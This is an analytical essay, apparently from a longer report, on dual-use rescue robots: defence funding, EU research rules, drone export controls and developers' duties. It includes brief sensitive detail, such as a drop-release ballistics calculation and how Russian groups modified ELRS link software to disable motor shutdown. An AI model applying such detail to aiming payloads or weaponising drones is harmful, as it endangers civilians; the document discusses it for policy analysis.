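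The army can check its own robots, but the enemy has little reason to trust the result. Chatham House found no examples of how authorities had supervised medical transports during a conflict, and no arrangements for independent verification when one side accuses the other of misuse. Hardware that makes switching roles slow and visible might help a little. For example, a casualty capsule could fit where the weapon mount goes, so that no robot could carry both.

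An army could avoid most of these checks by keeping some robots for medical work only. At one casualty for every 30 missions, it might not need many. But the TerMIT in ArmyInform's account was useful partly because it was already near the fighting when soldiers needed to get out. A commander with an empty supply robot and a wounded soldier will use the robot even if it isn't approved for medical work, so the checks have to be short enough for a frightened crew to complete in a minute or two.

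## Who pays for the research, and does it shape the tools?

The robot that collected the 77-year-old woman near Lyman belonged to an army. Rescuers far from any war have also relied on robots that defence agencies paid for. Defence funding could affect safety assurance as well as the machines, because whoever pays for a test has some say in what it measures, and tests without funding may never be developed.

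### From DARPA to the World Trade Center

DARPA launched its Tactical Mobile Robots programme in 1997 to develop robots that soldiers could carry in one or two backpacks. WIRED's *The New Mobile Infantry* (2002) puts the initial budget at $50 million over five years. John Blitch, an Army officer who took over the programme a year after its launch, had joined the rescue effort after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995 and then switched to disaster robots for his master's thesis. He was also the founding director of the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR). According to CRASAR's *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics*, the programme's logo showed a city and a pile of rubble because Blitch "was thinking of dual use".

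Blitch filled out retirement papers at the Pentagon on 10 September 2001. After the attacks the next day, Blitch drove to New York with a load of the programme's robots and phoned colleagues on the way to ask them to bring theirs. Platt's *The Use of Robots as a Search Tool* says that the city's emergency management office had asked for CRASAR directly. CRASAR coordinated four teams, from the companies iRobot and Foster-Miller, the US Navy and the University of South Florida. This was the first known use of robots to search collapsed buildings. Robin Murphy, who led the university's team, reports in *Trial by Fire* that most of the robots came out of the DARPA programme or were already in use by its contractors (Murphy, 2004).

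Between 11 and 21 September, rescuers called the robots out eight times and used them on four of those occasions to examine eight voids in the rubble. The robots found several sets of human remains but no survivors. A shoebox-sized robot made by Inuktun, designed for inspecting ducts and pipes, went out seven times, more than any other. Foster-Miller's Solem, designed for bomb disposal, went out once. It lost its radio link on the way back, and its safety rope broke when the crew tried to pull it free.

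The Inuktun robots had a colour camera and two-way audio, both of which Murphy recommends for every rescue robot, while the Solem had neither. The comparison wasn't fair, because most of the voids were less than a metre wide, which favoured the smallest machines. But it suggests that DARPA's programme mattered at least as much for bringing people and equipment together as for inventing the robots rescuers needed most.

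Civilian money mattered too. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds civilian research in the United States, originally paid for Murphy's work on rescue robots, according to *Shoebox-sized Robots Deployed in Rescue Effort at Ground Zero* (2004). Murphy's team had been studying rescue with a county fire service since 1999. At the World Trade Center, rescue teams preferred operators with such experience and kept anyone without field experience off the rubble.

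CRASAR later moved to the University of South Florida under Murphy, and then to Texas A&M University. By 2016 it had counted 49 more disasters in which people used robots. They used ground robots in 24 of them, and most of these were models that had been at the World Trade Center, including iRobot's PackBot, which DARPA had helped fund. PackBots searched the cathedral in Christchurch after the 2011 earthquake and worked at the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant. *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Arkin, 2014) lists armed versions of the PackBot, some that could taser enemy fighters and some with a lethal weapon system.

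Blitch had worried about this. "I don't want to go down in history as the father of weaponized robots," he told WIRED. In January 2002 the military called him back to active duty to assemble a team of robots.

### Prizes for finding survivors

DARPA has since held three large competitions with rescue scenarios. The Robotics Challenge, from 2012 to 2015, was a response to the Fukushima accident. Robots had to drive a vehicle, open a door, turn a valve and climb stairs while DARPA degraded their radio links. In the Subterranean Challenge, from 2018 to 2021, robots searched tunnels and caves for objects, including heated dummies that represented survivors. In the Triage Challenge, which DARPA launched in 2023 and planned to finish in 2026, drones and ground robots have to find casualties and assess their injuries from a distance.

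A fire service or an army could use all of these abilities. In the Subterranean Challenge, a team scored a point for each object it located to within five metres, which would be just as good a measure for finding fighters in a tunnel. DARPA also limited the number of reports a team could submit, a reasonable stand-in for a crew's limited time. But the limit rewards teams for reporting only what they are fairly sure of, and rescuers may want to hear about a spot with a 1% chance of a survivor.

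Another rule allowed only one person to supervise all of a team's robots. Rescuers and soldiers both need robots that can work without much help underground, where radio links fail. But the rule also fits an older military aim, "force multiplication", getting the same work out of fewer soldiers. Arkin, who wrote software for Tactical Mobile Robots, told WIRED that ten people might one day do what had once taken 40.

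From rescuers' experience in 2001, CRASAR found that responders preferred remote control for almost every job, because they wanted to see what the robot saw and change the plan immediately. Researchers had expected to give a robot a task and wait for it to come back. CRASAR also found that two people operated one robot much better than one person did, since a lone operator who was busy driving could miss a victim.

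DARPA's best-known competition, the Grand Challenge of 2004 and 2005, was a desert race for driverless vehicles. Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026) reports that DARPA regards its new off-road driving software, RACER, as fulfilling the race's original promise. In October 2025 the US Army used a RACER vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive charge to clear a lane through a minefield. DARPA is also offering the software to civilian companies. Defence Blog lists agriculture, mining, construction and transport as markets, but not rescue, perhaps because rescuers buy so few robots.

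### Who paid for the tests and the ethics software

The US Department of Homeland Security, a civilian department, paid for most of the work on response-robot tests. NIST also lists substantial support from the Justice Department, DARPA, the Army Research Laboratory and a Pentagon organisation for defeating improvised bombs. Military sponsors probably helped the tests spread from rescue teams to bomb squads.

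The priorities were different at a test site for military robots. In 2002 the Southwest Research Institute in Texas ran what WIRED called the only independent test facility for tactical robots in the United States. Its off-road course of mud, rocks and ramps covered in sand and gravel resembled the terrain in NIST's tests. But the engineer in charge was also developing a test of how well robots could avoid detection by a pack of aggressive dogs. Rescue robots work alongside search dogs, so a fire chief would have no reason to ask for that test.

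Defence agencies have paid for more of the ethics software. Arkin lists past or current grants from DARPA, the Army and the Navy, including one from Tactical Mobile Robots. Among civilian agencies, the NSF funded research on manufacturing, companion robots and Parkinson's care, and the Department of Energy funded work on nuclear waste. The slides give no amounts. The Army funded the ethical governor for armed drones, and the NSF funded its later application to Parkinson's care.

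Arkin also complained in 2014 that reducing ethical violations was not yet among the military's reasons for developing robots. Ten years later, DARPA announced ASIMOV, its ethics benchmark for weapons, but no one seems to have offered to fund a version for rescue robots.

Defence researchers sometimes promote rescue as a research problem. Schneider and Wildermuth work at Fraunhofer FKIE, a German institute that does much of its research for the defence ministry, and they propose search and rescue as a benchmark for all robots that work in difficult outdoor conditions. This is sensible because rescue demands many different abilities, and the benchmark could draw more researchers to problems that rescuers need solved.

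A benchmark's requirements can come from other competitions. Schneider and Wildermuth cite a suggested battery life of more than an hour for ground robots and add that this matches the length of contests such as the DARPA Robotics Challenge and ELROB, a European trial first hosted by the German army. The length of a contest is a poor guide to how long a robot must last in a collapsed building. At the World Trade Center, the average search of a void took under seven minutes, but the robots had to stay on much longer while crews waited for permission to enter.

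### Europe's civil and defence budgets

The European Union has tried to keep civilian and military research apart. Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027, requires "an exclusive focus on civil applications". *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) created the European Defence Fund, which pays for military research and development.

The civil rule applies to the purpose of the research and doesn't control who later buys the results, so a company could develop a search drone with Horizon money and then sell it to an army. The rule also doesn't keep military institutions out of civilian projects. Belgium's Royal Military Academy coordinated ICARUS, a search-and-rescue robotics project funded by an earlier EU research programme.

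The Defence Fund can't support lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against people. Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, describes this as the first legally binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. The rule covers only strikes against humans, so a weapon that attacks only empty vehicles or other drones seems to fall outside it. It also requires only the *possibility* of control, so a weapon with a setting that requires an operator's approval might qualify even if its users could turn that setting off. Early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures are exempt.

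Enforcement may be weak. ENAAT (2025), a network that campaigns against the arms trade, complains that the fund's legal and ethical checks rely mainly on applicants' self-assessments, which it calls a box-ticking exercise. It is also suspicious that the EU excluded no companies from the 2021 call under its general financial rules. That could mean the checks were lax or that no applicant broke those rules. An independent review of the applications would show which, but secrecy makes one difficult.

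The two budgets have recently become less separate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025) made a "targeted exception" to the civil rule for parts of the European Innovation Council (EIC), which supports young technology companies. It took effect on 23 December 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU expands strategic technology funding to include defence sector*. The EIC's Accelerator can now fund projects with potential civilian and military uses, as long as they advance the civilian use. Another scheme can invest in companies that make critical defence technologies.

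EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026) reports that companies with dual-use technology, including robotics, can apply for grants of up to €2.5 million and investments of up to €30 million, which are large sums for a small robotics company. The EIC also opened a separate €100 million call for defence companies, the first time an EU programme has offered to buy shares in them directly. At €30 million each, that call would cover only three companies.

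Horizon's successor, for 2028 to 2034, could go much further. Ekaterina Zaharieva, the EU's research commissioner, told Science|Business that it would be "open to dual use by default". Research ministers accepted the idea with conditions in September 2025, as reported in Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*. On 26 June 2026, the member states agreed on most of their negotiating position, which would make "dual-use by design" a principle for the whole programme and would allow some purely military projects in the EIC, up to a spending cap.

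The European University Association (EUA, 2026) objects to both, arguing that military uses should stay in clearly identified calls, with strong safeguards, to protect the programme's civil character. Such calls could also help with safety assurance. If a call states who will use a robot and for what, the developers know which use their evidence has to cover. In a project open to any use, they may put off that decision until the robot is built.

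Parliament's research committee adopted a position on 10 November 2026 by 67 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions, and asked for a budget of €200 billion instead of the €175 billion that the Commission had proposed. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026) reported that the full Parliament still had to vote and that talks with the member states would follow. Later that month, a study for Parliament urged the EU to prioritize dual-use technologies in its next long-term budget, according to European Science-Media Hub's *Europe's dual-use challenge* (2026). The civil rule therefore still covers most of Horizon Europe, and its future after 2027 is undecided.

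### How much of the money comes from defence?

There seems to be no good figure for the share of robotics funding, or of rescue-robot funding, that comes from defence. The Tactical Mobile Robots programme had $50 million for five years, but the money paid for robots with many purposes. CRASAR wrote in 2016 that the EU and Japan were funding several disaster-robot projects at $20 million to $35 million each, and that the United States had no dedicated programmes of that size. These figures can't be combined to calculate a share because they cover different years and mostly leave out what companies spent.

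Even with complete accounts, defence's share of the funding for a rescue robot would depend on what is counted. Suppose a defence agency spends $10 million developing a bomb-disposal robot and a civilian agency then spends $1 million adapting it for use in rubble. Defence paid for 91% of the robot's total development but none of the rescue project. Neither figure would include borrowed equipment, such as the thermal cameras that an Army laboratory lent to the teams at the World Trade Center.

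### Filling a gap or steering the field

The case for defence money is that rescuers were too small a market to pay for their own robots. According to Murphy, nobody in 2004 made a robot specifically for searching collapsed buildings, and none of the federal search-and-rescue teams owned a rescue robot. Little had changed ten years later. In 35 of 36 disasters, the agency that needed robots had to borrow them, according to CRASAR's *9/11*.

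Sales to rescue teams and local fire services would probably not have paid for years of research. The United States has 28 federal urban search-and-rescue teams, and WIRED gave the price of a PackBot in 2002 as $20,000 to $50,000. If every team had bought two at the top price, they would have spent $2.8 million in total. Tactical Mobile Robots spent that much, on average, in less than four months. Murphy argued in CRASAR's *Why It is Unethical NOT to Use Robots for Disasters* (2015) that rescue robots would not improve until professionals had them and a market existed. In 2016 CRASAR was still asking the public for $2,504 to cover the unpaid costs of a trip to help rescuers in Greece.

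The case against is that defence agencies pay for what soldiers need, and rescuers get whatever happens to suit them. Blitch had five requirements for a tactical robot, which can be compared with what Murphy learned in the rubble:

| Blitch's requirement | What rescuers needed |
|---|---|
| Get back up after a fall | Often better to work upside down, since a void may be too tight for the robot to right itself |
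| Recover from a lost link | The same, as the loss of the Solem showed |
| Know its own position | The same, but without satellite signals or reliable distance readings |
| Resist tampering | Much less important |
| Get around complex obstacles | Often climb over them or descend vertically, because there is no way around |

The overlap is considerable, which helps explain why the military robots were useful at all. The backpack requirement also happened to suit the rescue, because rescuers reached the site by commercial bus, and until 21 September they could take only robots that fit on it. But Blitch's list left out things that rescuers wanted, such as a way to talk to a trapped person and a body that crews could wash with disinfectant.

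Military demand can also take robots and people away from rescue. Murphy reported that rescuers had to wait a long time for the models used at the World Trade Center, partly because the US military wanted them too. Blitch's recall to military work took away an experienced rescuer. But large military orders may have kept manufacturers in business and lowered their prices, so the wait doesn't prove that rescuers were worse off overall.

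The two views are partly compatible because they compare defence funding with different alternatives. Tactical Mobile Robots clearly helped rescuers compared with no funding at all, but it probably gave them less suitable robots than a civilian rescue agency would have with the same $50 million. I think the first comparison is more realistic for the United States in 2001, since no civilian agency was offering that much. It is less convincing for Europe and Japan, which have funded rescue robots from civilian budgets. One Japanese robot that CRASAR admires is six metres long, crawls like a caterpillar and fits through five-centimetre gaps, a design that would probably not have come from Blitch's list.

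Defence money also seems less essential for drones, since rescuers often fly ordinary commercial quadcopters. The duct-inspection robots of 2001 had their own civilian market too. A rescue service can benefit from any larger market, whether military or civilian.

Better evidence would start with the proposals that funders rejected. If civilian agencies received few good proposals for rescue robots, defence money filled a gap, but if they received many and researchers then changed their plans to win defence grants, the money steered the research. Comparing the original proposals with the finished robots would show which features rescuers lost. Someone could also check whether rescuers' waiting times for robots rose and fell with military orders, and how many rescue researchers moved to weapons work.

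Europe's new exception makes it possible to measure the effect directly, because the Accelerator has opened to dual-use projects while most of Horizon Europe remains civilian until the end of 2027. Suppose that rescue projects fall from 30% to 20% of the Accelerator's robotics awards, and from 30% to 27% in the parts that remain civilian. The share would have fallen 7 percentage points further in the Accelerator, a difference that might be due to the new rule and would look like steering away from rescue. But if the Accelerator's robotics awards had also doubled from 20 to 40, the number of rescue projects would have risen from six to eight despite their smaller share.

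The numbers are made up, and a real comparison would have few projects to draw on. It would also have to account for companies that add a rescue scenario to an application for a military drone. The EU regulation requires the Commission to collect data on how the exception works. Those data would be useful for this comparison only if they included what each robot must be able to do, which users tested it, and how much money its maker received.

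## Where do export controls draw the line?

Export controls are laws that require a government licence to send certain goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. A search drone may need a licence even if it was built entirely with civilian money. The controls can slow the spread of assurance tools as well as robots, because sending safety software to a foreign customer is an export.

### Design, performance and buyers

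Munitions lists cover items designed or modified for military use. The US Munitions List is part of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. An armed military drone belongs on the list even if it is slow or fragile. The list changes often. In August 2025, the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) removed some items, added others and created a licence exemption for certain activities with unmanned underwater vehicles.

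Dual-use lists mostly classify items by technical thresholds, such as how long a drone can fly, so a fire service's drone can be listed even if nobody means to use it in war. The American list is part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The European Union's list is Annex I to Regulation 2021/821. EU member states license military goods under their own laws.

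Catch-all rules can require a licence for an unlisted item because of its buyer or intended use. Article 4 of the EU regulation applies when an exporter knows, or has been told by a government, that an item is for weapons of mass destruction or for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo. Those uses include building the item into a weapon and using test equipment to develop or maintain weapons. Robot test ramps ordered by an arms factory in an embargoed country could therefore need a licence, even though the instructions for building them are public.

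### The rules at the end of 2026

Many entries on Western lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-treaty group of 42 states that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, the members decide by consensus, normally at an annual plenary, and each runs its own national controls. Russia is a member, so it can block changes. China is not a member. The members still updated the lists in December 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The European Commission updated the EU list to match the following September. The additions described in The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) include chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits.

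The Missile Technology Control Regime, another informal group, covers drones because large ones can deliver weapons as missiles do. Its members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, Arms Control Association). Few rescue drones come close to that payload and range. The United States has loosened its interpretation of the rule for large drones, and since September 2025 it has reviewed their export much as it reviews the export of fighter aircraft (Kuramitsu, 2025).

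The United States and China both rewrote their rules for smaller drones in 2026. An American rule of January, printed in the Federal Register (2026), eased exports of drones that fly for less than an hour. In August the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) raised the main threshold to three hours. China's new rules took effect on 18 November, under China's Ministry of Commerce's *Announcement No. 49* (2026). These are the main provisions for drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight:

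| Feature | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Endurance under 3 hours | No licence for most countries | On the list only if the drone flies for at least 30 minutes and can handle gusts of 46.3 km/h; the exporter files a form before each shipment |
| Endurance of 3 hours or more | Licence for every country except Australia, Canada and the UK, with an exception for some allies | Licence |
| Range of 300 km or more | Stricter missile controls | Licence |
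| Spray tank | Stricter missile controls above 20 litres | Licence above 80 litres |
| Drone software | Depends on the drone it is for | Has its own entry, without the simpler procedure |

A drone that flies for less than three hours must average more than 100 kilometres an hour to reach 300 kilometres. The flood drone would cover 162 kilometres in three hours at 15 metres per second, so an ordinary rescue quadcopter is unlikely to come under the missile controls.

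Regulators raised the thresholds largely because drones already on the market exceeded them. BIS found that foreign companies were selling drones as good as the ones it was restricting. Guo Xiaobing, an arms-control specialist at a Chinese state think tank, similarly writes in Yicai's *Optimising Drone Export Controls Is Timely and Necessary* (2026) that crop-spraying drones that carry 40 kilograms were top models two years earlier and are now mid-range. A drone that can fly for three hours is still as useful to an army as it was before, so the thresholds are a poor guide to danger. The trade site DroneXL (2026) makes a related objection to the missile rules, which limit payload and range. It argues that a $500 drone can destroy a $5 million tank, and that its maker's advantage comes from production volume and quick software updates, which those limits don't measure.

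### Four items to classify

The American, European and Chinese export control lists all use the code 9A012 for drones, which makes the lists easier to compare.

| Item | Likely US category | Likely EU category |
|---|---|---|
| Search drone with a thermal camera and 40 minutes' endurance | 9A012.a.1, or a stricter part of 9A012 if the camera is listed | 9A012 if it can handle strong gusts; 6A003 for a listed camera |
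| An autopilot's fail-safe software | 9D004 if private; exempt if published | The same |
| Published test method | Exempt as published information | Exempt as information in the public domain |
| Ethical governor with a military's rules of engagement | Munitions List, Category VIII, for an armed military drone; otherwise probably 9D610 | National military list, under ML21 |

Whether a search drone needs an American export licence depends more on its camera than on the drone itself. The drone can go to most countries without a licence, but if it carries a listed camera, it needs one for every country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is worried that adversaries would buy cheap drones and remove the cameras.

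The camera entry has long exempted many thermal cameras that record no more than nine images a second, and the new drone rule seems to keep that exemption. This limit suits rescue fairly well, because nine images a second is plenty for finding a casualty who is lying still. It makes the camera worse for hitting a moving vehicle, since a drone diving at 30 metres per second moves 3.3 metres between images, compared with 1 metre at 30 images a second.

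The threshold for gusts suits rescue much less well. The flood drone's safety case covered winds only up to 10 metres per second, and the threshold of 46.3 kilometres an hour is about 13 metres per second. Redesigning the drone to fly safely in storms could put it on the Chinese list, and on the European list too if that list still follows the older Wassenaar wording. The United States dropped this threshold in August.

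The **fail-safe software** is the code that brings a drone home when it loses its radio link. Under the American rules, it has much the same status as the drone it is written for, so the same code could need a licence for a drone that can fly for four hours but not for one that can fly for 40 minutes. If the developers publish the source code for anyone to download, it normally falls outside the regulations.

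The August rule also tightened some controls. Wilson Sonsini points out that some drone software that wasn't on any specific list now has an entry, which makes it subject to checks on military users in countries such as China and Venezuela. A company may therefore need permission to send one of those users a safety update that makes a drone less likely to crash.

China puts more emphasis on this kind of software and knowledge. The new list includes autopilots designed for drones, sense-and-avoid technology and satellite navigation that resists jamming. Sense-and-avoid technology prevents collisions, and rescue drones need it when they work near helicopters. The simpler procedure covers only complete drones, so a Chinese company might be able to ship a 40-minute drone after filing a form, but need a full licence to share the drone's collision-avoidance technology with a foreign partner. The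 announcement doesn't make clear how the rules apply to code that is already public.

NIST's test procedures are public, so American and European controls on technology don't apply to them. ASTM charges for its standards, but US controls don't apply to those either, as long as anyone can buy them. It is less clear whether unpublished material is exempt. Detailed results from testing a military robot might reveal enough about its design to need an export licence, even if the test procedure is public.

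Arkin's published papers on his ethical governor can cross borders freely. A working copy loaded with an army's rules of engagement is harder to export because those rules are often secret, so secrecy law may block it even if no control list covers it. If the governor is for an armed military drone, American law probably treats it as software directly related to a defence article.

The answer is less certain for an unarmed scouting drone. According to the law firm Steptoe, BIS wants exporters to check a drone against the stricter military entry, 9A610, if they have added even one minor feature for a military customer that the civilian version lacks. An ethical governor would be such a feature even if it only restricts what the drone does, so adding one could make an otherwise commercial drone harder to export. There seems to be no published ruling on ethical governors, so a careful exporter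 would ask the government for a formal classification.

### Knowledge and help

The exercise shows that controls mostly follow hardware performance and military design, and that most of the knowledge behind safety assurance falls outside them. Engineers at a fire service and engineers working for an embargoed army can both read York's guidance on machine learning, NIST's test procedures and the Bristol proofs. Righetti and Boulanin find that robotics, unlike nuclear and biological research, has no specific regulation on publishing such work. The law rarely requires researchers to withhold it, though they can choose to.

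Assurance can also make other open work easier to misuse. Righetti and Boulanin point out that even experts may struggle to reuse code that nobody has tested or documented properly. Someone who tests an open-source autopilot and writes a clear manual for it helps every later user, including those who want to put explosives on a drone.

The exemption for research covers only work that researchers are free to publish, so it doesn't apply when a sponsor restricts publication. In 2008 a US jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, of illegally exporting technical data from an Air Force drone project, partly by giving Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to the data.

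China has an unusual export control that depends on how reliable a robot is. One new entry covers technology that lets people and land robots share control where communications are poor, a description that would fit many robots used in collapsed buildings. The technology needs a licence if it meets all five thresholds, including a response to spoken or written commands within one second and a success rate of at least 95% on missions in unknown environments. A developer who fixed a fault and raised the success rate from 94% to 96% could therefore need a licence for the improved version, depending on how it was tested. By NIST's arithmetic, 30 runs without a failure would support a 95% success rate with 80% confidence, but the Ministry of Commerce doesn't specify how many trials to run or what counts as an unknown environment.

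Under the ITAR, Americans provide a "defense service" when they help foreigners design, test, maintain or use a defence article, or when they train foreign forces. Under Section 124.1, the State Department must approve the arrangement even if all the information involved is in the public domain.

An American engineer needs no licence to post NIST's drone test online, even if a foreign army downloads it. If the engineer then spends a week helping that army adapt the test to its attack drones, the help probably needs approval. Helping a foreign fire service adapt the test to its unarmed commercial drones normally wouldn't. An army medical unit that evacuates casualties with commercial robots is a harder case, because the robots may not be defence articles but teaching the unit could still count as military training.

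The EU's dual-use regulation is more lenient about public knowledge. Article 8 requires permission for some technical assistance with listed items, for example when the provider knows the items are for a weapon of mass destruction, but it exempts transferring information that is in the public domain. National laws on military assistance may still be stricter.

The American distinction makes some sense because, unlike a downloaded document, an expert who spends a week with an army can find the mistakes in its tests. But the rule applies equally to help that would make a weapon less likely to hit civilians.

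### What controls cost rescuers

There is little public evidence on how often export controls delay rescue equipment. Governments don't seem to publish separate licence waiting times for disaster or demining gear. BIS expected its January rule to reduce licence applications by 30 a year, and estimated that each takes 29.4 minutes to submit. By these estimates, the rule saves all users combined less than 15 hours of paperwork a year. That figure excludes the wait for a decision and the orders that buyers never placed because they expected a wait.

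Export controls are likely to delay some rescue deployments. Even a short-endurance American drone needs a licence for Syria, where earthquakes killed thousands of people in 2023. American regulations have an exception for tools that professionals take abroad temporarily. This may help a visiting rescue team in some countries, but not a charity that wants to leave the drone with local crews.

Controls on military users can also block rescue work because they depend on the buyer as well as the purpose. In China, soldiers do much of the rescue work after earthquakes. An American company would need a licence to sell the Chinese army a search drone for that work, but could sell the same drone to a European fire service without one.

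China's export rules make it easier to send a drone abroad for a trade fair than for disaster relief. A Chinese company can send a drone with a five-hour flight time to a foreign exhibition after filing a form, provided that the event isn't a defence or police show and the company brings the drone straight back to China. The announcement setting out these rules has no similar provision for disaster relief.

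Governments have already recognised this problem in demining. Article 6 of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines prohibits "undue restrictions" on supplying mine-clearance equipment and information for humanitarian purposes. But the treaty doesn't define "undue", and neither the United States nor China has joined it.

American fire services now also face higher prices. Since 3 September 2026 the United States has charged a 100% tariff on many imported drones with thermal cameras, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026). If the importer passes on the full tariff, a drone that costs $6,000 before duty will cost $12,000. The rate is at most 15% for qualifying products from the EU and several other places. The tariff isn't an export control, but a month earlier China had tightened its own controls on exports to the United States. It now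 reviews every shipment of listed drones and key parts and allows no simplified procedure, as Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026) reports. An American fire service buying a Chinese thermal drone could therefore face both the tariff and the Chinese review.

### How civilian drones still reach fighters

The Islamic State has used commercial drones and open-source software for attacks in the Middle East for almost a decade, according to Righetti and Boulanin. A typical consumer quadcopter of the mid-2010s flew for less than 30 minutes, which put it below the usual threshold for an export licence. The control lists had never covered drones below that threshold, so fighters who used them didn't need to evade export controls.

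Ukraine and Russia have both used large numbers of Chinese consumer drones in their war. According to Guo, China's temporary controls of 2023 applied to drones above 7 kilograms that could easily be converted to military use. The small quadcopters that both armies use for scouting and dropping grenades often weigh about 1 kilogram.

In 2024 China replaced those controls with a much broader rule. It prohibited exporting any unlisted drone if the exporter knew, or should have known, that the buyer would use it for military purposes, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. In principle this covered even the smallest quadcopter. But a factory that sells 500 drones to a foreign wholesaler may never learn who buys them next, and it has little commercial reason to find out.

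China dropped that rule in the 2026 changes. Its general export-control law still requires a licence if an unlisted item might endanger national security or contribute to terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. According to Guo's summary, the law has no separate condition for ordinary military use, so a company selling small quadcopters to a foreign army may now have more freedom than it did in 2024.

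## What do robotics researchers and makers owe when their work can be weaponised?

Export controls don't cover most openly published robotics work, so researchers and manufacturers largely decide for themselves what to release and whom to sell to. Righetti and Boulanin find that both groups get little help with those decisions. Nothing encourages roboticists to assess the risks before they upload code or present a paper, and most technical universities don't teach engineers about misuse. This matters because a motivated person can build a mobile weapon from open designs and shop-bought parts, whereas few besides states can make nuclear or biological weapons.

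### Rescue software in a bombing raid

ArduPilot, a free autopilot program for drones, was developed partly around a rescue competition. From 2007 to 2014, teams in Australia's UAV Challenge had to search at least 3.7 by 3.7 kilometres of countryside for a dummy called Outback Joe and deliver a small bottle of water to it. Computerworld's *The Aussie open source effort that keeps a million drones* describes the dummy as ArduPilot's inspiration. CSIRO's *UAV Challenge* reports that one company also developed a fail-safe device in response to the 2009 event. The device monitors a drone's systems and shows whether the drone is fit to fly.

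In June 2025, Ukraine used drones running ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot software, to attack bombers at air bases deep inside Russia. The software handled navigation and let the drones continue along their paths autonomously, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy," wrote Chris Anderson, one of its creators, in a comment quoted in 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*.

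ArduPilot's code of conduct (ArduPilot, 2018) forbids its developers to knowingly support the weaponisation of systems that use the software, and the project can ban contributors who do. But this rule binds only the people who work on ArduPilot, and anyone can download the software. In a forum thread, *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a developer admitted that people had used the software as a weapon in numerous conflicts. The team also supports search-and-rescue equipment, which the developer said can be very close to a weapon.

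Another participant had "always cringed a bit" at the feature that drops bags of flour or fruit, because it solves the same problem as aiming a bomb. If a drone flies level at speed v and height h, anything it drops, whether water or a grenade, falls for √(2h/g) seconds and travels v × √(2h/g) metres forward, ignoring air resistance. At 20 metres per second and a height of 100 metres, the drone has to release its load about 90 metres before the target.

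The code of conduct also bars developers from knowingly helping with projects in which ArduPilot controls human lives, because it isn't certified for that. The code would presumably rule out a drone that flies an injured climber to hospital, as well as one that drops bombs.

### Scoring two releases

Righetti and Boulanin suggest that researchers use a risk matrix before they release anything. An assessor rates the likelihood of misuse and the severity of the harm, each from 1 to 3, and multiplies the two ratings. A low score may need no action, and a high one calls for drastic measures, such as not publishing. Their example labels some scores inconsistently. A 3 can be medium in the grid but is low in the key, and a 6 is high in the grid but both medium and high in the key.

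Those borders matter for the two releases below. One is open software that lets a swarm of drones divide up a disaster area and search it for survivors. The other is a fail-safe library that controls what a drone does when it loses its radio link. The scores are only illustrative.

| Release | How the assessor might reason | Likelihood × severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm search, as a paper with simulations | Few people could turn it into a weapon | 1 × 3 | 3 |
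| Swarm search, as tested code with a manual | An armed group could use it almost as it is | 3 × 3 | 9 |
| Fail-safe library | Armies will use it, but they could write their own | 3 × 1 | 3 |
| The same fail-safe library | Armies will use it, and the drones that carry it kill people | 3 × 3 | 9 |

The rise in the swarm project's score is justified because mature software takes less work to misuse, so its developers would need to score it again at each release. The fail-safe library's score rises only because one assessor counts the harm that the library adds and another counts all the harm done by drones that contain it. Righetti and Boulanin accept that the scoring is partly subjective and want people with different interests to take part, but those people won't arrive at a single score if they disagree about which harm to count.

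A Russian case shows how difficult the scoring can be. Both armies in Ukraine rely on Betaflight, open-source flight software that can make a drone drop, descend gently or fly home when it loses contact, and on ELRS, open-source software for the radio link. An article from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences describes how a group that had collected donations for Russian units began modifying ELRS in 2024. Normally the motors stop within seconds of a lost signal. The group lengthened that delay and removed the command to switch the motors off in flight, because Ukrainian jammers had been faking it. As a result, the drones' operators couldn't stop the motors in flight either, and some people were hurt.

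An assessor would have to decide whether those injuries count, and whether to blame the original software, whose developers had included the protection that the Russians removed. An assessor in Kyiv might also see an attack drone that stops an invasion as a benefit. Righetti and Boulanin don't treat all military use as misuse. An army could use ROS-M, the military version of the ROS toolkit, for a supply robot as well as an armed one.

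Whatever the score, developers have options between full release and secrecy, such as releasing software in stages, removing particular details or giving access only to people who identify themselves. For swarm search, it would be reasonable to publish the paper and the simulator and keep the mature code for registered rescue services, provided they could register before an earthquake. A limit on the number of drones would work only in compiled software, because a user could change it in open source code about as easily as the Bristol researchers reversed their helpful robot's behaviour.

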